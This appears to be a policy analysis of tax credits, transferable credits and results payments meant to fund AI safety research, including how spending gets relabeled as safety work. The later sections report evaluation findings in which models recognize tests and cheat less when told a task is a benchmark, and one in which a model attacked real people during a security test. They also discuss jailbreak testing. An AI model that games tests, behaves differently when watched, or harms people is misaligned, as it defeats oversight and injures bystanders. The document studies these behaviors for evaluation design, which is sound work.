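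Employee shares can reduce a company's taxable income below the profit it reports. Its accounts generally record the shares at their value when the company grants them, but the tax deduction usually depends on their value when employees receive them. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, so its deductions could far exceed the expense in its accounts. Anthropic might therefore report profits for some time before it owes much federal tax.

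The timing of research deductions also affects the size of a developer's tax loss. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports from leaked audited accounts that OpenAI had an operating loss of $8.8 billion in 2024, after spending $7.8 billion on research and development. If all of that research fell under the old rule, which allowed only a 10% deduction in the first year, about $7 billion of the deduction moved to later years, and the tax loss for 2024 was closer to $1.8 billion. In 2025 OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and had an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Immediate expensing applied by then, so much more of that loss probably counted for tax.

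Chips have a similar effect on companies that own them. Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) explains that the 2025 tax law lets firms deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment immediately. Servers, networking gear and cooling equipment all qualify, according to Quartz. A developer that rents its chips doesn't get this upfront deduction. Suppose a company earns $10 billion before equipment costs and buys $10 billion of chips. If its accounts spread the cost over five years, it reports a profit of $8 billion but has no taxable income. It can't deduct anything more for those chips over the next four years, so its tax bill rises unless it keeps buying more.

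### Where the main developers stand

| Company and period | Profit or loss | Evidence on federal tax |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $20.9 billion operating loss | Probably a large tax loss |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $1.26 billion operating loss | Uncertain: close to breaking even, but with potentially large share deductions |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $143.6 billion US profit | Paid $13.7 billion in cash |
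| Meta, 2025 | $79.6 billion US profit | Paid $4.1 billion in cash and held $7.85 billion of unused credits |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Large profit | Received $18.7 billion of tax breaks |

Alphabet, Google's parent, is the closest match to Developer A. It claimed a federal research credit of $2.1 billion and still paid billions in tax, according to the *Income Taxes* note in its 2025 accounts. Even so, it holds $771 million of unused federal research credits and does not expect to use most of them.

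Microsoft's figure comes from ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026). ITEP, a tax research group critical of corporate tax breaks, measures those breaks against a 21% tax on US profits. Groz (2026) cites an ITEP analyst who attributes close to $12 billion of Microsoft's saving to fast deductions for equipment. In an earlier ITEP article, *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, Gardner (2026) calculated that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together paid federal income tax equal to 4.9% of their US profits in 2025.

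Meta is a mixture of A and B. The *Income Taxes* note in its 2025 accounts lists $16.35 billion of unused federal tax losses alongside the unused credits. Groz puts Meta's tax saving from research at $12.6 billion. The tax value of research costs that Meta had not yet deducted fell by the same amount, from $16.7 billion to $4.1 billion, so the saving seems to have come mainly from deducting old costs early. Meta's research credits were worth another $3.9 billion.

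Those deductions did not protect Meta from the corporate alternative minimum tax, a 15% US tax on the accounting profits of very large companies. Meta had already counted the old research costs in its accounts in earlier years, so deducting them in 2025 lowered its ordinary tax but not the minimum tax. Meta concluded that the minimum tax would keep it from using some of its credits and other tax benefits, and recorded a valuation allowance, an accounting reduction for benefits that a company does not expect to use. It later recovered $8 billion of the $15.9 billion charge it had taken in 2025, after the Treasury changed how the minimum tax treats past research costs (Meta 2026). A company with $80 billion of American profits could still be unable to use a safety credit for years.

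### Paying in cash

A refundable credit would pay B $125 million now. Several countries pay research credits in cash, but they treat large companies less generously than small ones:

- Britain's main scheme pays a taxable credit of 20%. On $500 million of research, a loss-making company would keep $81 million after a notional tax, slightly more than a profitable one. Britain links the cash payment to the company's payroll taxes, which makes it harder for a shell company with no staff to claim.
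- France gives 30% on the first €100 million of research and 5% above that, or €50 million on €500 million of research. Large companies must wait three years for a refund of whatever they have not used.
- Canada reserves its most generous refundable credit, 35%, for smaller companies and limits it to a few million dollars of research a year. A large foreign-owned developer would get a 15% credit that it could only carry forward.
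- Australia has long limited cash refunds to companies with annual turnover below A$20 million.

B would therefore get prompt cash only in Britain. One reason governments set these limits is that small firms respond more strongly. Another is that cash refunds attract false claims from people who have never paid tax.

The US payroll-tax offset avoids part of that problem because a firm must have real employees on whom it owes tax. Its current limits exclude every frontier developer. Suppose Congress removed those limits for safety work, and B had 5,000 employees who each earned at least $184,500 and averaged $400,000. In 2026 an employer owes 6.2% on the first $184,500 of each salary and 1.45% on all of it, so B would owe about $86 million and could use that much of its credit at once. But a developer that replaced researchers with AI agents would gradually lose the benefit.

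### Selling the credit

B could instead sell its credit. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created such a market for clean-energy credits. The owner can sell a credit once, for cash, to an unrelated company that owes tax. The seller pays no tax on the price, and the buyer cannot deduct it. Credits have typically sold for roughly 90 to 95 cents on the dollar. At 93 cents, B would receive about $116 million for a credit that saves the buyer $125 million in tax. The buyer would keep the remaining $9 million of public money, before either side paid brokers, lawyers or insurers.

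Buyers check the claim because, if the IRS later finds that the credit was too large, they must repay the excess and may owe a 20% penalty on top. They ask for documents, guarantees and often insurance. Confirming that an experiment was safety work would be much harder than confirming that a solar farm exists and produces power, so buyers would probably demand a bigger discount or refuse uncertain credits. The 2025 tax law has also reduced the tax that many large companies owe, so they have less need for other companies' credits. Developer A could be one of the buyers, and part of B's subsidy would then go to its rival.

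The 2022 law also introduced direct payment, in which the IRS treats the credit as tax already paid and refunds it. This mainly serves organizations that owe no income tax, such as universities and nonprofits. Ordinary companies can use it for only a few credits, including the carbon capture credit, and for a limited number of years. A safety credit could have the same time limit, which would cover B's loss-making years without committing the government to permanent refunds.

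| Form of the credit | What B receives | Cost to the government today | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, used after five years | $125 million later, worth $85 million now | $103 million | Takeovers to acquire unused credits |
| Refundable | $125 million now | $125 million | False claims for cash |
| Payroll offset with no cap | $86 million now, $39 million to carry forward | Just under $125 million | Padding the payroll share of safety work |
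| Transferable, sold at 93 cents | $116 million now | $125 million | Inflated credits that buyers cannot check |

### The global minimum tax

Other countries' tax rules also distinguish between refundable and nonrefundable credits. The global minimum tax, which many countries but not the United States have adopted, aims to make multinational groups with revenue of €750 million or more pay at least 15% tax in each country where they operate. If a group pays less, a government can collect a top-up tax.

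The calculation divides the group's tax in a country by its income there. A nonrefundable credit counts as a reduction in tax. A credit that the government must pay in cash within four years counts as income instead, and so does one that companies can readily sell near its full value. Suppose a group earns $1 billion in a country, owes $210 million of tax and receives a $125 million credit:

- nonrefundable: ($210 million − $125 million) / $1 billion = 8.5%
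- refundable: $210 million / ($1 billion + $125 million) = 18.7%

With the nonrefundable credit, the group's tax rate is 6.5 points below the minimum, so it could owe a top-up of $65 million, before an allowance for staff and physical assets. That would cancel more than half of the subsidy. The group would owe no top-up if the credit were refundable.

Two changes agreed in January 2026 make refundability less important. The first lets groups with an American parent avoid most top-up taxes, except those that a country charges on profits earned within its borders. An ordinary US safety credit should therefore not cause a top-up tax for OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet. The second protects some nonrefundable incentives for research and production, normally up to 5.5% of the group's payroll or depreciation in the country, whichever is larger. If the group in the example had a $1 billion payroll,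 $55 million of its credit would be protected. Its rate would rise to 14% and the top-up would fall to $10 million. Refundability still matters for developers with a foreign parent, and for a country such as Britain that wants to subsidize safety work at an American company's local laboratory.

### Would cash change what B does?

Unlike small firms, frontier developers are not short of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic then proposed to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $62 billion. A refund of $125 million is about a tenth of 1% of the cash it already had.

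A refund could still increase safety work by making each extra dollar of it cheaper. Suppose B would spend $400 million without a credit and has an elasticity of 0.3, the cautious figure for large firms. A refundable 25% volume credit would add $30 million of safety work, while an ordinary credit, worth 17% to B, would add about $20 million. Making the credit refundable would therefore add $10 million of work at a public cost of about $21 million, which is poor value. With an elasticity of 1, it would add $32 million of work at a cost of $29 million.

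The unequal price of safety work is a better reason for refunds than the extra cash an ordinary credit gives established firms. A would receive $40 million more than B in present value for identical work, and supporters of refunds can argue that this could make a race less safe. But $40 million a year is unlikely to decide who leads, given that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

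The choice of base matters more than either argument. If the credit covers only spending above a fixed $400 million, and B would have spent exactly that much anyway, then at an elasticity of 0.3, making the credit refundable still adds about $10 million of work but costs only about $3 million. Congress could therefore afford to refund an incremental credit in full, even to rich companies.

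## Detecting relabeled spending and safety-washing

A fixed base keeps a credit cheap only if the spending above it is real. Relabeling means reporting ordinary spending as qualifying spending without changing what anyone does. Each relabeled dollar above the base earns Developer A the full 25 cents.

### How a company could relabel $50 million

Suppose A has 200 engineers who earn $400,000 each and mostly improve its chatbot. If their managers record 40% of their time as safety work instead of 10%, A's claim grows by $24 million. A can add the full cost of a $10 million project on following users' instructions by renaming it "alignment with user intent." A also runs a $100 million training job. Safety training takes up 4% of the chip-hours, but A charges 20% of the cost to safety because a fifth of the planning team works on safety, which adds another $16 million. Together, these changes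 increase the claim by $50 million without changing any of the work.

Whether this is fraud depends on what the managers knew. Recording hours they know nobody spent on safety is fraud. Charging 20% of the training job to safety when they suspect an auditor would accept only 4% is aggressive classification. Other cases are ambiguous, such as a tool that helps engineers both find deceptive behavior and fix ordinary bugs.

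Tax Cloud (2025) reports a British government analysis that attributed about 90% of faulty claims for research tax relief to misreading the rules and fewer than 10% to outright fraud. But an investigator can rarely tell an honest misreading from a deliberate one.

Safety-washing means presenting capability research or ordinary product work as safety work, and it can involve new projects as well as relabeled spending. For example, a credit might lead a company to start a project that makes its chatbot more obedient, because the work fits the legal definition of alignment and also pleases customers. A tax auditor would find nothing wrong, since the claimed hours would be accurate, but the public would gain little safety. Only a narrow definition of safety work can prevent this. Better scores on safety benchmarks would not prove that the project improved safety, since many of those scores rise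 with capability.

### When relabeling pays

Relabeling $50 million at a 25% credit rate gains A $12.5 million. If the IRS finds out, A must repay the money and owes a 20% penalty of $2.5 million. With a probability q of detection, A's expected gain is

(1 − q) × $12.5 million − q × $2.5 million

This is positive unless q is above 83%. For a penalty equal to a share f of the wrongly claimed credit, the break-even probability is 1 / (1 + f):

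| Penalty on top of repayment | Relabeling pays unless the chance of detection is above |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 75% (the US penalty for civil fraud) | 57% |
| 200% | 33% |
| 400% | 20% |

The credit rate does not appear in the formula. A lower rate reduces how much A can gain but not the chance of detection needed to deter A.

Even an 83% chance of detection may be too low to deter aggressive classification. A company with a reasonable legal argument can often avoid the penalty, so it risks little by trying. The IRS examines the largest companies far more often than small ones, so A should expect an audit. Recognizing the relabeled items is harder than choosing A for an audit.

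Relabeling can also make a weak credit look effective. Suppose A would spend $400 million on safety without a credit, the base is fixed at that amount, and A responds to the credit with $30 million of extra safety work. If A also relabels $50 million of other spending, its reported safety spending rises by $80 million. An economist who trusted the reports would estimate an elasticity of 0.8 instead of the true 0.3. Relabeling would also raise the cost of the credit from $7.5 million to $20 million, so each dollar would buy $1.50 of extra work instead of $4.00.

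### What Chinese and American firms did

The most detailed evidence comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021). *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* studies a program that taxes a firm's profits at 15% instead of 25% if it spends a large enough share of its sales on research. From 2008 the threshold was 3% for large firms, 4% for medium ones and 6% for small ones. A large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 27 million could reach the threshold by relabeling 3 million yuan of office costs as research, which would save it 10 million in tax.

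The researchers used tax records from about 300,000 manufacturers a year. They found many firms bunched just above the research-intensity threshold for their size, though without the tax cut the number of firms should change smoothly as research intensity rises. They fitted a smooth curve to the firms far from each threshold and used it to estimate how firms near the thresholds would have behaved without the tax cut. In 2011, large firms in the affected range reported 24.5% more research than this estimate. Large foreign-owned firms, which had low tax rates before 2008, started to bunch only after losing those rates.

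Bunching alone does not show whether the extra research was real. Chinese accounts list research as a type of administrative expense, so Chen and colleagues could check whether other administrative costs changed. They fell abruptly at each threshold. Among large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The researchers found no similar drop in other cost categories and no sign that firms were misreporting their sales.

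They then fitted a model in which each firm chooses how much research to do and how much other spending to relabel as research. On average, 24.2% of the research that participating firms reported was relabeled spending, and the share ranged from about 4% to 42% across most firms. Real research still rose, by 16.4% at the median firm. Firms with fewer good research opportunities relabeled more. Some of the drop in administrative costs could reflect more careful accounting or a real shift of resources, but the other results barely changed when they assumed this was true of a quarter of the drop.

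In an earlier version of the study, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) attributed 30% of the increase in reported research to relabeling. The published figures imply a larger share. If a firm reports 100 million yuan of research and 24 million is relabeled, it does 76 million of real research. If the program raised real research by 16.4%, the firm would have done about 65 million without it. Reported research therefore rose by about 35 million, of which about two-thirds was relabeled. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median.

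A would have less incentive to relabel under a 25% credit than Chinese firms just below the threshold had. Relabeling 3 million yuan of costs would earn 750,000 yuan under such a credit, compared with 10 million yuan under the Chinese threshold. But the Chinese firms relabeled even though they had to pass a special audit to qualify.

American evidence is more limited, partly because tax returns are confidential. *Limits of tax regulation* (2019) examines strategic classification under the US research credit, where firms also have reason to label spending in ways that raise their claims. Rao found a shift toward qualifying research, which relabeling may partly explain.

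### Britain's record

Error and fraud made up 17.6% of the cost of Britain's research tax relief in 2021–22, or £1.34 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). The rate in the scheme for small and medium companies was about 25% (TaxWatch, *The SME R&D tax relief scheme*). TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?* reports that the total was nearly four times what the tax authority, HMRC, had first estimated. HMRC learned the true scale only after it began auditing claims at random.

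The table gives the later estimates from HMRC's 2025–26 accounts. The expenditure credit was mainly for large companies until 2024, when it became the main scheme for companies of all sizes.

| Year | Small-company schemes | Expenditure credit, all companies | Expenditure credit, large companies only | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 14.7% (£652 million) | 3.3% (£107 million) | 0.8% (£21 million) | 9.9% (£759 million) |
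| 2023–24 | 11.1% (£347 million) | 3.2% (£146 million) | 1.3% (£47 million) | 6.4% (£493 million) |
| 2024–25 (projected) | 11.0% (£253 million) | 3.1% (£189 million) | 1.3% (£62 million) | 5.3% (£442 million) |
| 2025–26 (projected) | 11.0% (£131 million) | 4.4% (£344 million) | 1.3% (£66 million) | 5.3% (£475 million) |

HMRC has put more staff on these claims since 2021–22. One in five claims faced an enquiry in 2024, compared with one in 20 two years earlier, according to the accounting firm Dunkleys. Since August 2023, companies have also had to submit a form that describes their projects, breaks down the costs and names any tax adviser who helped.

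HMRC credits the form with reducing bad claims, but the largest fall, from 17.6% to 9.9%, came before the form became compulsory. The later fall in the small-company scheme, from 14.7% to 11.1%, is not statistically significant. The figures for the last two years are projections, so they cannot show whether recent measures worked. HMRC will probably not have audit results for 2025–26 until its 2028–29 accounts.

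The low rate for large companies is encouraging for a credit aimed at frontier developers, but HMRC checked the two groups differently. It opened full enquiries into 350 claims from small and medium companies, and 33% of the 334 it had completed included some ineligible spending. For large companies, experienced staff carried out 106 desk reviews, which are more likely to catch an excluded type of cost than an hour charged to the wrong project.

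If A relabeled spending at the British rate for large companies, $6.5 million of its $500 million claim (1.3%) would be wrong. At the Chinese rate, $121 million would be wrong. Neither study examined relabeling between two kinds of research, which A's engineers may switch between several times a day.

### Would rich developers bother?

Arbel thinks this danger is small. He argues it would be "economically irrational" for developers to design elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research, especially since exposure would hurt their reputations.

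The reputation argument has some force. If exposure cost A another $50 million in lost business, relabeling $50 million would become unprofitable once the chance of detection passed 19%, instead of 83%. Chen and colleagues also found that larger tax cuts led to more relabeling, so a modest credit should attract less of it. But tax returns are confidential, and a dispute over how to divide the cost of a training job is unlikely to become a scandal. OpenAI's unmet computing pledge, which Arbel himself cites, suggests that fear of embarrassment is not always enough.

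Relabeling doesn't require an elaborate scheme either, since a few tax specialists could change the allocation rules for far less than $12.5 million. Chen and colleagues' model implies that overstating research slightly costs little, but that the cost rises steeply as the overstatement grows. Developers would therefore be more likely to exaggerate many items slightly than to invent a large fake program.

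Arbel's case for the credit assumes that a modest subsidy can redirect a rich company's resources, which also gives reason to expect relabeling. A company that would reassign engineers to safety work for 25 cents on the dollar has at least as much reason to reclassify existing spending as safety work, since that costs it less.

### Defenses and what they cost

In an earlier paper, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), Arbel does treat safety-washing as a problem. He would rely on detailed safety documentation, emerging industry benchmarks and the IRS's experience with research tax claims. But the IRS has mostly had to distinguish research from other business activity, whereas a safety credit would require it to distinguish safety research from other research.

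Advance approval would resolve some of the doubtful cases. In May 2026, HMRC began a pilot that lets small and medium companies ask about up to two complex or risky parts of a claim and aims to answer within 40 days, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Launches Advance Assurance Service for R&D Tax Claims* (2026). That is a long wait for an AI team. Approval might also have stopped A from renaming the $10 million project, but not from moving $40 million of staff time and computing costs, because it doesn't cover how much A later charges to an approved project.

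Project-level reporting captures those costs if developers must record the purpose of each computing job before it runs. The paperwork can be a heavy burden for small claimants, though frontier developers could manage it easily. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, HMRC warned that nearly half of recent claims risked being invalid because companies had left out the new form.

The Chinese study suggests that officials should ask for more than the safety accounts. If A also had to report its capability and product spending, officials could see whether a $50 million rise in safety spending coincided with a $50 million fall elsewhere. That would not prove relabeling, because a successful credit should also move money from capability research to safety. Officials would still have to check whether the engineers and chips were doing different work than before.

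Tax auditors can confirm hours and invoices, but they need technical reviewers to judge what the work was for. Suppose a company claims 100 projects of $5 million each, ten of them relabeled, and reviewers examine 20 at random. They have a 90% chance of picking at least one relabeled project, but on average they will pick only two of the ten. If the company has to repay the credit only on those two, it keeps the credit on the other eight and still profits from relabeling.

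Congress could instead let officials apply the error rate in the sample to the whole claim. If the reviewers recognize every relabeled project they see, A will on average repay the full $12.5 million plus the penalty. If they recognize only half, A still gains $5 million on average. The 83% threshold now applies to the share of relabeled projects in the sample that reviewers recognize, instead of the share of projects they examine. Ten reviewers at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which is small compared with a $125 million credit. But few people have the expertise, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Random reviews also burden honest companies, as an adviser complains in Taxation's *Learning from the R&D tax relief enquiry process*.

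The 2025 proposal requires publication, which is better evidence of a project's purpose than of its cost. A good paper from a $2 million project doesn't show whether the claimant claimed $2 million or $20 million for it.

Recapture, or taking the benefit back later, does little by itself to deter relabeling, because without interest or a penalty, a false claim gets the developer a free loan. Recapture could help against safety-washing if the law set conditions that a developer must keep meeting, such as publishing its results within two years. But a developer that sees a 20% chance of losing the credit will treat a 25% credit as worth about 20%.

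Higher penalties also discourage honest claims. Suppose a developer claims a $10 million credit for a $40 million interpretability tool, and the claim has a 30% chance of rejection. If the penalty is 20% of the credit, the developer's expected gain is $6.4 million, or 16% of the tool's cost. If the penalty is 100%, the expected gain falls to $4 million, or 10%. Congress could reserve heavy penalties for costs that developers conceal, and charge only repayment and interest on doubtful items that they flag in their claims. Reviewers would then examine every flagged item.

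A developer's researchers know best whether a safety project is real. In large cases, US law already entitles a whistleblower to 15% to 30% of what the IRS collects. If A had to pay back $12.5 million plus a $2.5 million penalty, the reward would be $2.25 million to $4.5 million. That may not persuade an employee whose shares in the company are worth more to come forward, and such cases can take years. Some reports will come from employees who sincerely disagree with their managers about what counts as safety, so the technical reviewers would have to judge those claims too.

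## Paying for verified safety results instead of spending

A spending credit pays for inputs, so officials have to decide which of Developer A's hours and chips went into safety work. A results payment avoids that decision. The government chooses a test and pays a fixed sum to any developer that passes, regardless of what it spent or how it passed, so Developer A would earn nothing by relabeling a training job as safety work.

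A results payment can also reward work that the research credit leaves out, such as experiments by A's researchers in London or on A's own chips. It can even reward a decision to keep a dangerous feature out of a product. But A bears the whole cost of failure, whereas a credit still pays 25 cents on the dollar for a good experiment that finds nothing. Results payments, like prizes and purchase commitments, are therefore better suited to targets that engineers expect to reach than to exploratory research.

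### Discounts, certificates and penalties

Jensen's *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of joint work with Trager and Emery-Xu, compares three policies for an AI race. The first is a discount on the inputs to safety research. Under the second, an auditor examines developers' spending plans and certifies those that meet a safety threshold, and certified developers get a subsidy on all their spending. The third penalizes developers that miss the threshold and gives the others no subsidy. All three promote safety better than a general discount on compute, but certificates and penalties can promote it significantly more than the discount on safety inputs, and at a lower cost.

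The threshold applies to the safety a developer will achieve with the subsidy, not to its earlier record. A government therefore doesn't have to subsidize only the more careful developer, a choice that can push a rival to cut corners.

The race model of Jensen and colleagues helps explain the ranking. Take the same two developers as before, each with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and suppose that the prize is worth $10 billion. To keep the example simple, the certificate earns a fixed payment instead of a subsidy on all spending. Solving the equations gives:

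| Policy | Safety compute | Performance compute | Chance of a disaster | Public cost per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | unchanged | 9.8% | nothing |
| 25% off safety compute | up 26% | up 6% | 9.1% | $106 million |
| $106 million for a developer whose own risk is at most 3.5% | up 37% | down 25% | 6.9% | $106 million |
| $106 million fine for a developer whose own risk is above 3.5% | up 37% | down 25% | 6.9% | nothing |

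For the same money, the payment for verified safety results lowers the risk by 2.9 percentage points, while the discount on safety spending lowers it by 0.6. Developers must reach the standard to earn the payment, and the cheapest way to do so includes holding back performance, because more capable systems are harder to keep safe. If that effect is weaker (θ = 0.5 instead of 1.5), the payment is still about three times as effective as the discount.

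The fine gives developers the same incentive at no cost to the government, and developers might even welcome it. In the example, each developer's expected gain from the race rises from about $2.6 billion to $3.0 billion, because each benefits from the other's caution. Jensen compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to be careful but being careful alone would put them at too great a disadvantage. Developers might then prefer a harsher penalty if that is what it takes to restrain their competitors. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support common rules because the rules ease the pressure to sacrifice safety.

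These results depend on auditors knowing each developer's true chance of causing a disaster, which nobody can measure today. Suppose instead that a developer that meets the standard passes the test with probability h, and one that falls short passes with probability f. A payment of T then gives developers an incentive worth only

(h − f) × T

If h is 90% and f is 50%, the $106 million payment works like a $42 million payment based on a perfect test. In the example, it takes about $85 million to change the developers' behavior, so they would carry on as before and still collect the money about half the time.

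### Work that the test does not measure

Even an accurate test can do harm if it covers only part of the job. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measurable tasks discourages work on the others, because time spent on them reduces the bonus the employee can earn. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect teaching creative thinking. If the unmeasured work is important enough, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus.

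Suppose an AI company has 100 safety researchers. Half work on blocking jailbreaks, which a test can measure, and half look for hidden deception, which no test measures well. If a payment for verified results makes the jailbreak work 25% more valuable to the company, and both kinds of work have similar diminishing returns, the company will move about six people to jailbreaks. If the payment triples the value, it will move 25. The public loses if those people would have prevented more harm by looking for deception.

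Holmström and Milgrom suggest putting easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. Congress could similarly pay for results on measurable safeguards and offer a tax credit for spending on other research, although projects in the two programs would compete for the same researchers.

Rwanda's health system provides unusually good evidence, because some clinics were paid for results while others received the same average amount with no conditions. Officials chose largely at random which districts would start first. *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda of payment to primary health-care providers for performance* (Basinga and colleagues, 2011) studied 166 clinics over about two years. Paying for results increased births in clinics by 23%, preventive visits for children under two by 56%, and preventive visits for children aged two to four by 132%.

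But the payments did not increase the number of women who completed four prenatal visits or of children who received all their vaccines. A clinic earned $4.59 for a delivery but only 37 cents for a woman's four prenatal visits, which also depended more on the patient. Inspectors also scored each clinic's quality of care, and a low score reduced all its payments. Later trials were less favorable to paying for results. De Walque and colleagues (2022), in the World Bank's *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, found that clinics given unconditional money often improved about as much as those paid for results.

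### Results that outsiders can confirm

A few results in AI security are fairly easy to check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. A program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

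According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of computer. They address whether a program can crash, misuse memory or fail its own internal checks. They do not cover how an AI model behaves, though similar proofs could cover the software that guards A's model weights or confines its AI agents.

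A proof checker also does not check whether A has proved what the government wanted to know. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human labor went into writing and reviewing the statements to prove, and a full cryptographic protocol can require people to check a thousand lines of them. The government's experts should therefore write the statement. Otherwise, A could be paid for proving something true but useless. The experts would also have to reset the price often as proofs get cheaper. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel once took 20 person-years, and a price based on that much labor would now be far too high.

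Reports of security flaws are also easy to confirm, but officials would have to decide what to pay for. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. By November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, more than half without that outside review, and knew of 629 repairs. At $10,000 each, the government would pay $50.9 million for the reports or $6.3 million for the repairs. Only repairs protect the public, but the company cannot make volunteers adopt a fix. Paying for confirmed reports that come with a working patch would be a reasonable compromise.

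Outside reviewers should also decide how serious each flaw is. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports an early check of 1,752 flaws that Claude had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved one of those ratings. Duplicates can also inflate the count. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says some of the dashboard's totals fell in November because many reported flaws were duplicates. The government should not pay a company for finding flaws in its own code, since that would reward careless programming.

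Resistance to jailbreaks is harder to measure, but it can be done. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long expert testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, though the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system. Needing more expert time makes an attack harder, but the time needed also depends on the testers' tools, so an unchanged model could do worse next year.

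### Tests that models recognize

Tests of whether a model will deceive, cheat or disobey are much less reliable, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 an alignment evaluation, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

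A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily change its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits, which also examined the model's internal activity. The audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

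A small experiment suggests that recognizing a test can greatly change a model's behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. But if the government paid for a cheating rate below 10%, Fable 5.2 could qualify for the payment by recognizing the test while still cheating in a third of its attempts elsewhere.

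A large payment could worsen the problem. A developer might train its model on many similar tests until it passed, and the model might learn mainly what tests look like.

Failing a behavior test is more informative than passing one. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. Officials could therefore take money back from a company when its model fails a behavior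 test, without paying the company when the model passes.

### Who would do the testing

Evaluators who work inside a company can see the most. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company gives up any veto over what METR publishes. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let OpenAI redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

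Embedded evaluators could check results that outsiders cannot see. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes testing a developer's specific claims, such as that its monitoring covers every internal use of AI agents and would catch an agent that went rogue.

The independence of safety evaluators is in dispute. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. These objections would matter more if METR's verdict decided who received tens of millions of dollars.

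A government institute needs developers' cooperation, though not their money. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI offers to help develop standards and says it does not want to impose them. Leicht, in *Send them in*, argues that the US government should secure access to the laboratories for outside evaluators. A results payment could secure that access without a mandate, because a developer that refused would not be paid.

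The independent auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could check results too. But an auditor has reason to please a client that chooses and pays it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that addressed this problem by assigning auditors to factories at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. A safety scheme could copy all three measures. Developers could still redact the public report, but the agency that pays should see all the evidence.

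### A results payment for Developer A

Blocking help with biological weapons is a suitable first target, because the public gains much more from it than A does and testers can measure it fairly well. The terms might be:

| Term | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Target | A's most capable public model gives useful help with at most 1% of disguised requests about biological weapons, and refuses at most 2% of harmless biology questions |
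| Test | An evaluator that the government assigns and pays sends both kinds of question through ordinary customer accounts |
| Hidden test set | 1,000 requests of each kind, new for every test |
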